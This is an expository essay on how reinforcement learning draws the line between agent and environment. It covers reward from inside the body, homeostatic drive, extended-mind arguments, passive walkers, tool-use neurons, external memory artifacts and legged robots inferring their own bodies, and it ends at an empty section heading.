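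Sutton and Barto place the boundary at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Most people know where their arms are with their eyes shut, but this does not make the arms part of the agent. If knowledge set the boundary, it would move every time the agent learned something, and the agent would have no fixed environment to learn about.

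Research on animal movement often treats the body as a separate category. Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems*, distinguish an agent, a body it controls and senses through, and an external environment. In many animals, the nervous system is the agent, and the muscles, skeleton and senses are the body. When they write down the learning problem, however, they include both the body and its surroundings in the environment, and the state covers both. They call the division a modelling choice, to be judged case by case.

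In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin illustrates a drawback of the rule with passive walkers, mechanical legs whose shape alone lets them walk stably without motors or sensors. Under the control rule, a passive walker is entirely environment, yet it does something that other robots need a policy to do. Martin concludes that researchers should look for ways to redraw the interface so that it includes what the body does by itself. A defender of the rule can reply that it identifies what chooses the actions, not what explains the walking. That seems right, but it also means that the agent may be a small part of the explanation of what an animal does.

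### Driving at four levels

Sutton and Barto's driving exercise shows that the line between agent and environment could be drawn in many places. They name only the actions, so the observations below are one reasonable choice among several.

| Level | Sample action | Observations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | tense the right calf slightly | view ahead, position of the limbs, pressure on the foot | limbs, car, road |
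| Pedals and steering wheel | press the brake halfway | view ahead, speedometer | car, road |
| Tyre torques | apply more torque to the left rear tyre | speed of each wheel, path of the car | road |
| Destination | drive to the station | time, traffic, location of the car | the driver's own driving, car, road |

The boundary between agent and environment moves outwards as a driver's actions are defined first as muscle twitches, then as movements of the pedals, then as forces at the tyres. The agent grows from something like a nervous system to the driver and car combined. If the action is instead the choice of a destination, the boundary moves back inside the driver's head, and the limbs and the skill that moves them become part of the environment.

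Taken strictly, the control rule excludes some of these levels. A driver cannot set tyre torques at will, because the engine may stall, so that level suits an electronic traction controller better than a person. A driver with cramp cannot press the brake at will either. Sutton and Barto leave the exercise open rather than using the rule to choose one level, and they write that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes. In practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task determines where the boundary goes.

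Timescale is one reason to define actions at different levels for different tasks. Muscle twitches may be the right level for throwing darts, but they are too brief to be useful for planning a flight across a continent. Sutton and Barto suggest that a single agent could work at several levels by using *options*. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. For example, an agent could select the option "drive to the next junction" once, and the option's policy would then supply pedal and steering movements until the car got there.

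### Agents inside other agents

A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that monitors the robot's battery and sends commands to its control system. This agent's environment is the rest of the robot and the robot's surroundings. They also describe pairs of agents in which one agent's high-level decisions are part of the state the other faces.

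Suppose a scheduling program sets the target temperature for a thermostat. The program's action, say "20 degrees", reaches the thermostat as an observation, along with the temperature reading from the room. The scheduler is therefore part of the thermostat's environment, while the thermostat, the heater and the room make up the scheduler's environment.

Factorising a history into agent terms and environment terms makes this precise. The unreliable thermostat's run of on, cold, on, warm, off, warm had a probability of about 0.10, the product of three terms from the thermostat and three from the room. Suppose the thermostat behaves this way when the scheduler sets its target to 20 degrees. The scheduler chose the target but none of the three switch settings, so all six terms belong to its environment, which gives this run a probability of about 0.10 after the single action "20 degrees". The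 scheduler now has to learn the thermostat's policy, and the scheduler's environment changes whenever somebody replaces the thermostat or the thermostat itself learns.

### Rewards from inside the body

Reward is harder than muscle to assign to the environment, because pleasure and pain seem to belong to the creature that feels them. Sutton and Barto still treat reward as external because it defines the task, but by "external" they mean beyond the agent's control, so reward can arise inside the body. They compare it to a signal in the brain rather than to an object such as food, and they allow that memories, ideas and even hallucinations can trigger it. Evolution shapes reward in animals, as a designer does for an artificial agent. An animal cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave it a liking for certain tastes. Someone who wants to eat better cannot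 simply decide to enjoy cabbage as much as cake.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redraw the standard diagram with the environment split into an *internal environment* and an *external environment*. They do so because "the critic is in an animal's head", where the critic is the part of the environment that computes the reward. The agent sends its decisions to the internal environment, which turns them into actions on the external environment. The internal environment also receives sensations from the external environment and passes states and rewards to the agent. The agent and the internal environment together make up what we would ordinarily call the organism. A pat on the head, for example, is an external stimulus that becomes a reward only when the internal environment converts it into one. Singh et al. (2010), in *Intrinsically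 Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, also have all reward come from the internal environment.

The split has a practical purpose. Engineers usually write a new reward function for each problem, whereas an animal's motivational system does not need redesigning when the problem changes. Chentanez and colleagues built a simulated playroom to see what a general-purpose reward could do. It contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. Starting from nothing, an agent needs a sequence of 14 actions to make the monkey cry out. The internal environment rewards a change in light or sound by a constant times $1 - p$, where $p$ is the event's probability under the agent's learned model. With a constant of 1, an event with a probability of 0.2 gives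 a reward of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 once the probability has risen to 0.9. The agent repeats the event while it is still surprising, gets better at producing it, and then moves on, keeping what it has learned as an option that it can use in harder tasks.

This design is a harder case for the control rule, because the reward now depends on what the agent has learned. But the agent cannot set its level of surprise directly. It can affect the reward only by acting and learning, so it still cannot change the reward arbitrarily.

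### Hunger, thirst and temperature

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* makes a more specific proposal about what the internal environment computes. Its background is the body's tendency to keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. Ashby called these the essential variables and defined survival as keeping them within bounds. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 will quickly kill him. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive a reward from such variables. Let $h_{i,t}$ be the level of variable $i$ at time $t$ and $h_i^*$ its ideal level, or setpoint. The *drive* measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

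$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises, and Keramati and Gutkin need $n > m > 1$ to match animal behavior. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that lacks only glucose has a drive equal to the square of its shortage.

| Condition of the animal | What it eats | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
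|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units short of glucose | 1 unit | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 units short of glucose | 2 units | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 units short of glucose | 1 unit | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| no shortage | 1 unit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 units short of glucose and 4 of water | 1 unit | 22.63 | 18.36 | 4.27 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, a larger portion is worth more than a smaller one, and thirst makes food less rewarding. The same unit of glucose can bring a reward anywhere from −1 to 7, depending only on the condition of the body. The learner could not predict the reward from a state that left out the body's condition, so in this theory its state covers both the body and its surroundings. Predicting reward is therefore a stronger reason than verbal convenience to count the body as part of the environment.

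One might worry that such an agent would starve itself in order to enjoy eating later. Suppose the drive is 16. Eating enough at once earns 16. Letting the drive rise to 25 first and then eating earns −9 and then 25, which also adds up to 16. So without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid the detour. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the detour is worth only −9 + 22.5 = 13.5. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. In discrete steps with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, it follows from rearranging the sum:

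$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t).$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of future drive. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are therefore the same objective.

In some cases an agent responds to an external cue by acting only on its own body. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers an animal's temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learns to respond in advance by choosing, after each cue, between doing nothing and starting a response that warms its body. Warming up beforehand keeps its temperature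 closer to the setpoint, so it loses less reward.

Later research has kept this framework. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explicitly treats the body's internal dynamics as part of the environment. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt appetite.

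### The objection that organisms judge for themselves

A rabbit eating clover receives no numerical reward from the meadow. Its own brain makes the experience a good one, so it seems strange to say that the environment supplied the reward. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes a line of research in which the environment only moves from one state to the next, and the agent evaluates the changes within itself.

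The reply is that the "environment" includes not only the meadow but also whatever in the rabbit's brain turns the taste of clover into a reward, since the rabbit cannot rewrite that. In the rival approach, as Mathewson describes it, evolution constructs the reward function, and the agent likewise cannot directly modify it within its lifetime. People do acquire a taste for coffee, but they do it by drinking coffee, much as they would act to change any other part of their environment. An agent that could tamper with the machinery behind its reward would not fit this description. The two sides therefore largely agree on the facts and disagree about what to count as the agent.

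The choice of words still affects what we can compare. Mathewson notes that an external reward gives several agents a common standard, which is lost if each agent has its own reward. Under the control rule, a rabbit and a fox in the same meadow face different environments, because different things reward them. Under the rival view, they are different agents in the same environment. A biologist studying the meadow may well prefer the second description, while an engineer comparing two learning programs on one task needs the first.

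### Whether an agent controls itself

The reply relies on the control rule, so it matters whether that rule leaves anything inside the agent. Memory may fall outside, because a fixed rule updates the agent state and the agent cannot set it arbitrarily, just as people cannot forget a tune at will. Sutton and Barto seem willing to accept that memory is part of the environment. They assume that a preprocessing system, nominally part of the environment, supplies the agent with its state, which can include memories or uncertainty about where an object is. They also count decisions about what to think about as possible actions. On this account, much of what people ordinarily call the mind belongs to the environment, and the agent is something smaller.

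The agent's output has the same problem. Suppose the thermostat's last reading was warm, its heater has just been running, and it now commands "off", but one time in ten the relay sticks and the heater stays on. When the heater really goes off, the next reading is warm with probability 0.8, and when it stays on, with probability 0.4. The thermostat controls the heater imperfectly, so the rule puts the relay in the environment and makes the command the action. The probability of a warm reading after the command "off" is then

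$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76,$$

and the thermostat has complete control over its action again. But the circuit that issues the command may be faulty too. In an animal, the command comes from neurons, whose activity, as Sutton and Barto note, is partly noise. One can move each fault into the environment in the same way, and the agent shrinks every time. Even its policy is not something it can change arbitrarily, since a learning algorithm changes the policy in response to rewards, and no agent can adopt the best policy just by wanting to. Read strictly, the rule leaves no agent at all.

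The view holds up if we read "arbitrary" control more generously, to mean that the modeller considers every possible policy $\lambda$ and holds everything else fixed. The formalism allows this, because any $\lambda$ can face a given environment $e$, and $e$ receives whatever action $\lambda$ returns. Someone who wants the best way to use a given memory will then count the memory as environment, and someone who is also designing the memory will count it as part of the agent. This is probably the best version of the view, and it fits the remark that choosing a task settles the boundary. But we cannot use the rule to draw a boundary until we have decided what to hold fixed. An engineer who designs a robot's legs and controller together has reason to count both as the agent, whereas the design of the legs is fixed for the controller once it is installed.

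## The body and its surroundings as part of the mind

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking takes place in the body as well as the brain, and some would include things outside the body, such as notebooks and roads. They think that treating the body as environment gives a poor picture of a mind, because it leaves a small agent managing a large body from inside.

People often confuse three claims. The weakest is that cognition depends causally on the body, which almost nobody denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) notes that even Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate substances, did not think his mind was merely lodged in his body like a pilot in a ship. A stronger claim is that the body is a *constituent* of cognition, so that some thinking consists partly of what the limbs and sense organs do. *Extended cognition* is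 the claim that tools and surroundings can be constituents too. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, use chess to show how a constituent differs from a cause. The board and pieces are constituents of the game, while a pizza that gives the players energy only helps to cause it.

An interface of actions and observations easily accommodates causal dependence, because the environment function $e$ can include the body. The two stronger claims conflict with the control rule, because they treat things the agent cannot change at will as parts of the mind.

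### Haugeland's argument against an interface

The philosopher John Haugeland argued against a boundary between mind and body in *Mind Embodied and Embedded*, a 1995 essay that also appears in his book *Having Thought* (1998). His argument starts from what makes something a separate part of a system. Location is a poor guide to this. Adams and Maher give the example of a philosophy department with offices scattered across a campus. It is still one department because its members work closely together and send the dean only a brief report.

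Haugeland defines an interface as a point of contact where components interact in well-defined, reliable and relatively simple ways. If two things interact in a rich and unstructured way, there is no interface between them, and they are better seen as one component. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described an ant whose winding path across a beach depends more on the shape of the sand than on anything in the ant. Haugeland replies that if the path depends on constant close contact with the details of the surface, then to understand it we should treat the ant and the beach as a unit.

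The same reasoning applies to the nerves between the brain and the fingers. Haugeland argues that because these nerves carry a great many signals with no simple structure, it is wrong to describe a mind sending instructions to a separate body. He also counts some roads as part of the mind, though he makes no such claim for the liver or the intestines. He gets from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road, staying on it and getting off at the end. A memorised map would count as part of his ability to find the way, so he thinks the road should too.

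Haugeland denies that the nerves are a natural place to divide the system. This does not refute the formal interface $(A, O)$, since $O$ could contain every pattern of activity in a million nerve fibres.

Andy Clark, a philosopher who shares much of this outlook, thinks the definition is too strict. In *Reinventing Ourselves*, he points out that computers on a very fast network exchange huge amounts of data yet remain separate machines, because anyone can unplug one and connect another. He therefore treats an interface as a well-defined point where parts can be detached and replaced. By that test, there is an interface between a hand and a rake but hardly one between a brain and a hand. Haugeland's conclusion about fingers may therefore hold even if his reason for it fails, but his conclusion about the road probably doesn't, since a driver can leave one road and join another.

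In the blog post *Haugeland on Systems*, the philosopher Ken Aizawa raises a different objection. Anatomists speak of the muscular system, although the muscles that move the eye do not interact with those of the calf. A common function and a common mechanism seem to unite them. One commenter replied that this makes them a collection, not a system, and Aizawa agreed that there are probably several concepts of a system. Haugeland's own text is compatible with this, since he writes that which interactions matter depends on what we are trying to understand. His position is close to Ashby's view that the line is partly conceptual. For example, we may need to treat a pianist's brain and fingers as a unit to explain how the pianist plays a fast passage, but not to explain why the pianist chose the piece.

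### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers give another argument that tools can be part of the mind. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Excluding it because it is outside the skull would assume that the mind ends at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

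Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down new information in a notebook he always carries. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also hears about the exhibition, but she remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if everything inside his head had been the same before he read the entry.

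Clark and Chalmers count a written record as part of a person's mind only if the person relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

Haugeland's test would exclude Otto's notebook, since reading an address is a slow and simple exchange. Clark and Chalmers answer this objection with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory has only a narrow connection to the rest of her brain. Lucy may think less efficiently, but she still believes what she can recall. Adams and Maher present the road and the notebook as two instances of one argument from rich interaction. That seems mistaken, because Otto's case depends on reliable access to the notebook, not on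 how much information he exchanges with it.

The best-known objection to the extended mind comes from Aizawa and Fred Adams. They accuse its supporters of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerves, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles.

Adams and Maher reply that nobody argued this way. Haugeland said only that he and the road together make up a larger system, not that the road becomes part of him. Close interaction is also just one step in the argument, which starts from the premise that a memory is part of a cognitive system. The notebook interacts with the rest of the system as a memory would, so it is functionally equivalent to a memory and therefore part of the system too.

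This clears the argument of the simple fallacy, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim of equivalence. Adams and Maher compare two uses of a pencil. Someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" has already worked out the answer, so the pencil only records it. In long multiplication, the positions of the digits on the paper help produce the answer. They also admit that close interaction isn't enough to make something part of the mind, because a bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system, yet none of the jumper's thinking takes place in the cord.

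Their remedy is a criterion for what makes a system cognitive. The system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean, which involves a kind of self-criticism. Otto and his notebook might meet this criterion, since Otto can notice that an entry is wrong and cross it out. But Otto himself seems to do the noticing, so a critic can say that the notebook is still only something he uses.

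### Legs that walk by themselves

Robotics offers better evidence that a body can do work we might credit to a controller. Clark's *The Active Body* (2008) describes the motorless passive walkers that the engineer Tad McGeer studied in 1990, which developed from toys, some from the nineteenth century. Gravity powers them, and their only control comes from simple mechanical linkages, such as a knee and a pairing of inner and outer legs that keeps them from toppling sideways. On a gentle slope they walk smoothly and look surprisingly human.

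Passive dynamics can save a walking robot a lot of energy. Engineers measure a walker's efficiency by the energy it needs to carry a unit of weight a unit of distance. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled the angles of its joints precisely, scored about 3.2, while humans score about 0.2. A powered robot that Collins and Ruina built around passive dynamics in 2005 also scored about 0.2. The details of a body can matter in ways its builders do not expect. Puppy, a running robot with springs in its legs, tended to slip on its aluminium feet. When rubber pads reduced the slipping, it began to fall over, because the slipping had been helping it settle into a stable way of running.

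Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard use the term *morphological computation* for cases where the body's shape and materials do some of the processing that a brain would otherwise have to do. If thinking is a form of computing, then the body does some of the thinking.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, accepts the facts about bodies but argues that saying a passive walker "offloads" computation is only a metaphor. Nobody designed the walker to compute, and it doesn't compute unless everything does. Some bodies compute more literally. One robot computes a simple logical function, and researchers have used masses on springs and soft, octopus-like arms to reproduce the behaviour of complicated mathematical systems. Hoffmann regards these as demonstrations with little practical use. He argues that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to survive, and that a good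 body makes the nervous system's job easier.

Hoffmann seems to be right about the walker. A leg can save a brain some computation without computing anything itself, just as a downhill road saves a cyclist effort without pedalling. The walker therefore shows that the body is a constituent of walking, but not whether it is a constituent of thinking. Haugeland's argument is unaffected, because it concerns how closely body and brain interact and does not depend on either one computing.

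### Macaques with rakes

Tool use also raises the question of whether the brain treats the skin as a boundary. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura studied macaques that had learned to pull in out-of-reach food with a rake. The monkeys needed two weeks of training to do this skilfully. The researchers then recorded single neurons in the parietal cortex that respond to both touch and sight. Maravita and Iriki review this experiment and later research in *Tools for the body (schema)* (2004).

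Some of these neurons responded both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near it, and the area in which they responded to objects moved with the hand. After a monkey had raked in food for five minutes, this area had expanded in some neurons to include the whole rake. Other neurons responded to touch around the shoulder and neck and to objects seen within arm's reach, and their visual area grew to cover everything within reach of the rake. These areas did not change when a monkey just held the rake. Neurons that responded to touch on the fingers did not change either, perhaps because a rake extends a monkey's reach but not its grip.

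Clark takes these changes to mark the difference between incorporating a tool and merely using it. The macaque's brain comes to treat the space around the end of the rake as nearby, so the animal doesn't seem to measure the rake and calculate what it can now reach. In another experiment in the Maravita and Iriki review, monkeys watched their own hands on a video screen while they used the rake, and the visual areas formed around the image of the hand. When the researchers filtered out everything except a spot at the tip of the tool, the areas formed around that spot. This complicates any attempt to use these neurons to mark the limits of the mind, because the mind would then extend to a spot on a screen.

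Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues found that people moved their arms differently after using a mechanical grabber (*Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, 2009). The researcher Michael Arbib, quoted in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, objected that the tool might have changed the participants' map of space rather than their map of the body.

The macaque recordings don't support the idea that the skin is a special boundary. They give little support to the claim that tools are part of thinking itself, since all the neurons that changed were inside the skull. The recordings also fit the view that the body is part of the environment. If a brain has to learn what its arm does, it isn't surprising that it learns about a rake in much the same way.

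### Trails as memory

Otto's notebook is a thought experiment, but *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) measures how much internal memory an external record saves a reinforcement learning agent. The paper defines an *artifact* as an observation $o$ that guarantees that some different observation $o'$ came earlier. For example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded corner, she can be certain that she has seen the page unfolded before.

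Their theorem concerns a history $H$ that contains $m$ observations, at least one of them an artifact. It states that there is a shorter sequence $H'$, with $m - 1$ observations, that is just as useful for predicting the next observation:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To prove this, remove the earlier observation $O_{t-k}$ and keep the artifact. The chain rule for mutual information gives

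$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H').$$

The last term measures how much more the missing observation would help someone who already knows the rest. The artifact determines what that observation was, so the term is zero. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation per artifact, provided the artifacts refer to different observations.

The proof assumes something the definition does not guarantee, that the artifact determines what the agent saw at a particular earlier step. A folded corner shows only that Alice saw the unfolded page at some point. If the delay varies, the last term can be nonzero. The theorem also concerns the number of observations, not the number of bits. An ideally compressed record would already use no bits for an observation that the rest of the history determines. The result is therefore modest, and the experiments matter more.

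In these experiments, an agent had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had a faint pattern of random black dots, and the agent saw an image of its own cell and the eight around it. It could not see the goal or the walls. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start, so its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal. The simpler agents used Q-learning and estimated the value of each of four movements as a weighted sum of the pixels. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights, their measure of memory, and ran each agent 30 times. The table gives the average total reward.

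| What was visible on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
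| landmarks (circles, squares and so on) | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| the agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues say that an agent *externalizes memory* if it would need more internal capacity to do as well without the artifacts. Their experiments test whether a small agent that can see a path does at least as well as a larger agent without one. The agents got no reward for following the path. With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights per movement reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per movement. Telling all 169 cells apart would take at least 169 weights, but an agent that can see the path only needs to connect a few pixels with the right direction.

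However, agents with more weights also saw more of their image. An agent with 16 weights saw only the central 4 by 4 pixels. About 10% of the background pixels were black, so roughly thirty of the 169 cells would have looked blank to it. The path may have helped partly because the agent could see it in cells where it saw no dots.

Martin and colleagues also tested DQN agents, which use neural networks and saw the whole image whatever their size. Seeing the shortest path helped nearly all of them, but the evidence that it saved memory is weaker. An agent with two layers of 32 units reached the goal 4,442 times with the path visible, while one with three layers of the same width reached it 4,179 times without the path. But a two-layer agent without the path reached it 4,355 times, so most of the difference came from having fewer layers.

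The shortest path also differs from Otto's notebook because the experimenters drew it, so it gives the agent directions but doesn't record anything the agent did. The fading trail is a closer match, because the agent's own movements produced it, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest. An agent with a trail and 256 weights reached the goal 7,599 times, significantly more than an agent with 400 weights and no trail. However, agents without a trail happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256, and the largest of them, with 576, did better than the 256-weight agent with a trail. The result for landmarks depends on the same dip at 400 weights.

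Martin and colleagues argue that their artifacts meet the conditions philosophers have set for external memory: it should be useful for making decisions, it should be open to change, and some process should select what is relevant. The fixed paths, however, fail the second condition because the agents could not alter them. Martin and colleagues suggest that the conditions may need refining, since reading seems to matter more than writing in learning to navigate.

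### Whether this is extended cognition

The ordinary interface can describe everything in these experiments. Suppose the thermostat's heater has a lamp that glows if the heater was on in the previous step. Without the lamp, the thermostat has to store its last setting to predict the next reading. With the lamp it can look, so one bit has moved from the agent state to the observation. The set $O$ now has six members instead of three, and nothing else in the formalism has to change. (The lamp records an action, so it falls outside the paper's definition of an artifact, but Martin and colleagues think the extension would be straightforward.)

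In the grid, too, the path reaches the agent as pixels in $O$, and the trail results from actions in $A$. Martin and colleagues even count a robot's camera as part of the environment. Their measure of externalized memory needs a boundary between agent and environment, because working out how many weights the path replaced requires counting the weights inside the agent. The experiments therefore support the claim that an agent's need for memory depends causally on its surroundings, but they do not show that the path is part of its thinking.

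Clark and Chalmers anticipated this kind of redescription. They agree that one can always explain Otto's behaviour as a series of inputs and actions, but they call the explanation needlessly complex. It has to cite Otto's belief that the museum is at the address in the notebook, and then what the notebook says, whereas nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. This is a fair point about Otto, whose notebook is always there, but it is less convincing for the grid, where a designer has to decide how much memory to build and needs to know what happens when the path is missing.

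If Otto's notebook and Inga's memory deserve the same treatment, both could be parts of the mind or both could be parts of its environment, and the likeness between them does not settle which. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers mention Simon's suggestion that memory inside the head is itself an external resource that we search in thought much as we search the world. They approve of treating internal and external memory alike, but they suspect that Simon's version would make the mind too small for most people's tastes. The control rule also puts memory outside the agent.

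## What learning robots show about the body's place

If a robot's body belongs to its environment, the robot should be able to adapt to a changed body much as it adapts to new ground. Engineers can test this by restricting a leg or strapping a battery to the robot's back. Most robot learning research has not addressed this question, though. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, that engineers usually design the body by hand and treat it as a fixed part of the environment, so that only the controller learns.

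### The body as a context variable

To let the body vary, researchers collect its masses, limb lengths, joint limits and torque limits into a list $c$, called the *context*. Each value of $c$ gives a different Markov decision process, and the whole family is a *contextual Markov decision process*. Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, write it as

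$$M(c) = \big(S^c,\; A^c,\; p^c(s' \mid s, a),\; r,\; p^c(s_0)\big).$$

The superscripts mark what depends on the body, and $p^c(s_0)$ is the probability of each starting state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ takes the body's description $c$ as an input and should earn as much reward as possible on average across all the bodies.

The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, weighs 15.7 kg. If its legs push it straight up with a total force of 250 newtons, its upward acceleration is the force divided by the mass, minus gravity: 250/15.7 − 9.8 = 6.1 metres per second squared. With a 5 kg load on its back, the same push gives 250/20.7 − 9.8 = 2.3 metres per second squared. The state and the action are the same in both cases, but the next state is different.

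If nobody tells the robot what it is carrying, $c$ becomes a hidden part of the state, and the robot has to infer it from the history, as with any belief state. In this example one push is enough. A robot that pushes with 250 newtons and measures an acceleration of 2.3 m/s² can work out that it weighs 250/(2.3 + 9.8), or about 20.7 kg. Real sensors are noisy and a real robot may be unsure of many parameters at once, so it needs a longer history.

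### Inferring the body from its movements

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) gave a Go2 this ability. They first trained a walking policy in simulation on randomly altered bodies, giving it each body's true joint limits and trunk mass as input. They then froze the policy and trained a second network to estimate those values from the last 20 time steps (0.4 seconds). On the robot, the policy uses these estimates in place of the true values.

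In simulation, Li and colleagues compared this system with three other policies. One always assumed an ordinary Go2, one knew the true values, and one went straight from the history to an action without estimating $c$. The system performed almost as well as the policy that knew the true values, and the policy that skipped the estimate generally did worse on altered bodies. On the real robot, they compared the system only with the policy that assumed an ordinary body. They ran ten trials in each condition and counted a fall or a violent joint movement as a failure.

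| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation | Average distance without | Average distance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 | 1.0 m | 2.4 m |
| front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 | 0.8 m | 1.8 m |

The robot also changed its gait to suit its body. With a restricted leg, it kept that foot on the ground as a crutch and swung the other front leg forward. Li and colleagues describe its walking with a nearly locked leg or a 5 kg load as stable, but that is generous, because seven in ten trials failed with the locked leg and half failed with the load. They did not test a fully informed policy on the hardware, so it is unclear whether poor estimates caused the failures or the policy would have failed even with accurate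 ones. Software restricted the leg by pushing its joints back whenever they left the allowed range, so the leg was not actually damaged.

A robot can also adapt without an explicit estimate of $c$. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single policy that takes in a long history and controls robots that were not in its training. When the researchers cut a robot's lower legs down, the policy took seven or eight seconds to adapt by swinging the thighs widely. In very unstable cases, it needed several attempts to adapt. This is much slower than 0.4 seconds, but nobody had to decide in advance which facts about the body mattered.

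In both studies, the robot learned about its body while trying to walk. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, trained simulated robots to move for no other purpose than finding out what their bodies were like. The reward was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[e^{-L_{\text{joint}}/\tau} + e^{-L_{\text{general}}/\tau}\right],$$

where $L_{\text{joint}}$ and $L_{\text{general}}$ are the mean squared errors of a network's estimates for the joints and for the body as a whole, and $\tau$ is a constant. Perfect estimates earn a reward of 1. The robots were two quadrupeds and two humanoids, with bodies that varied widely.

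The network estimated total mass to within about 0.25 kg for robots weighing up to 100 kg. It did much worse on rotor inertia, a measure of how hard it is to set a motor spinning. Its error was about 0.005 kg m² on a range from 0 to 0.015. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 0.00375, so the network seems to have learned almost nothing about this parameter.

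The motors' maximum torque and speed were the hardest parameters to identify. The robots had learned to stand still and make small or medium movements, because a fall would end the episode early, and a robot that never strains its motors cannot find out how strong they are. Bohlinger and Peters do not compare these robots with ones that move for another reason, so their results do not show how much the deliberate search helped. But the pattern of errors is what one would expect if the body is part of the environment, since an agent learns about the parts of its surroundings that its actions reveal, and it seems to learn about its motors in the same way.

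### Why a description of the body is not enough

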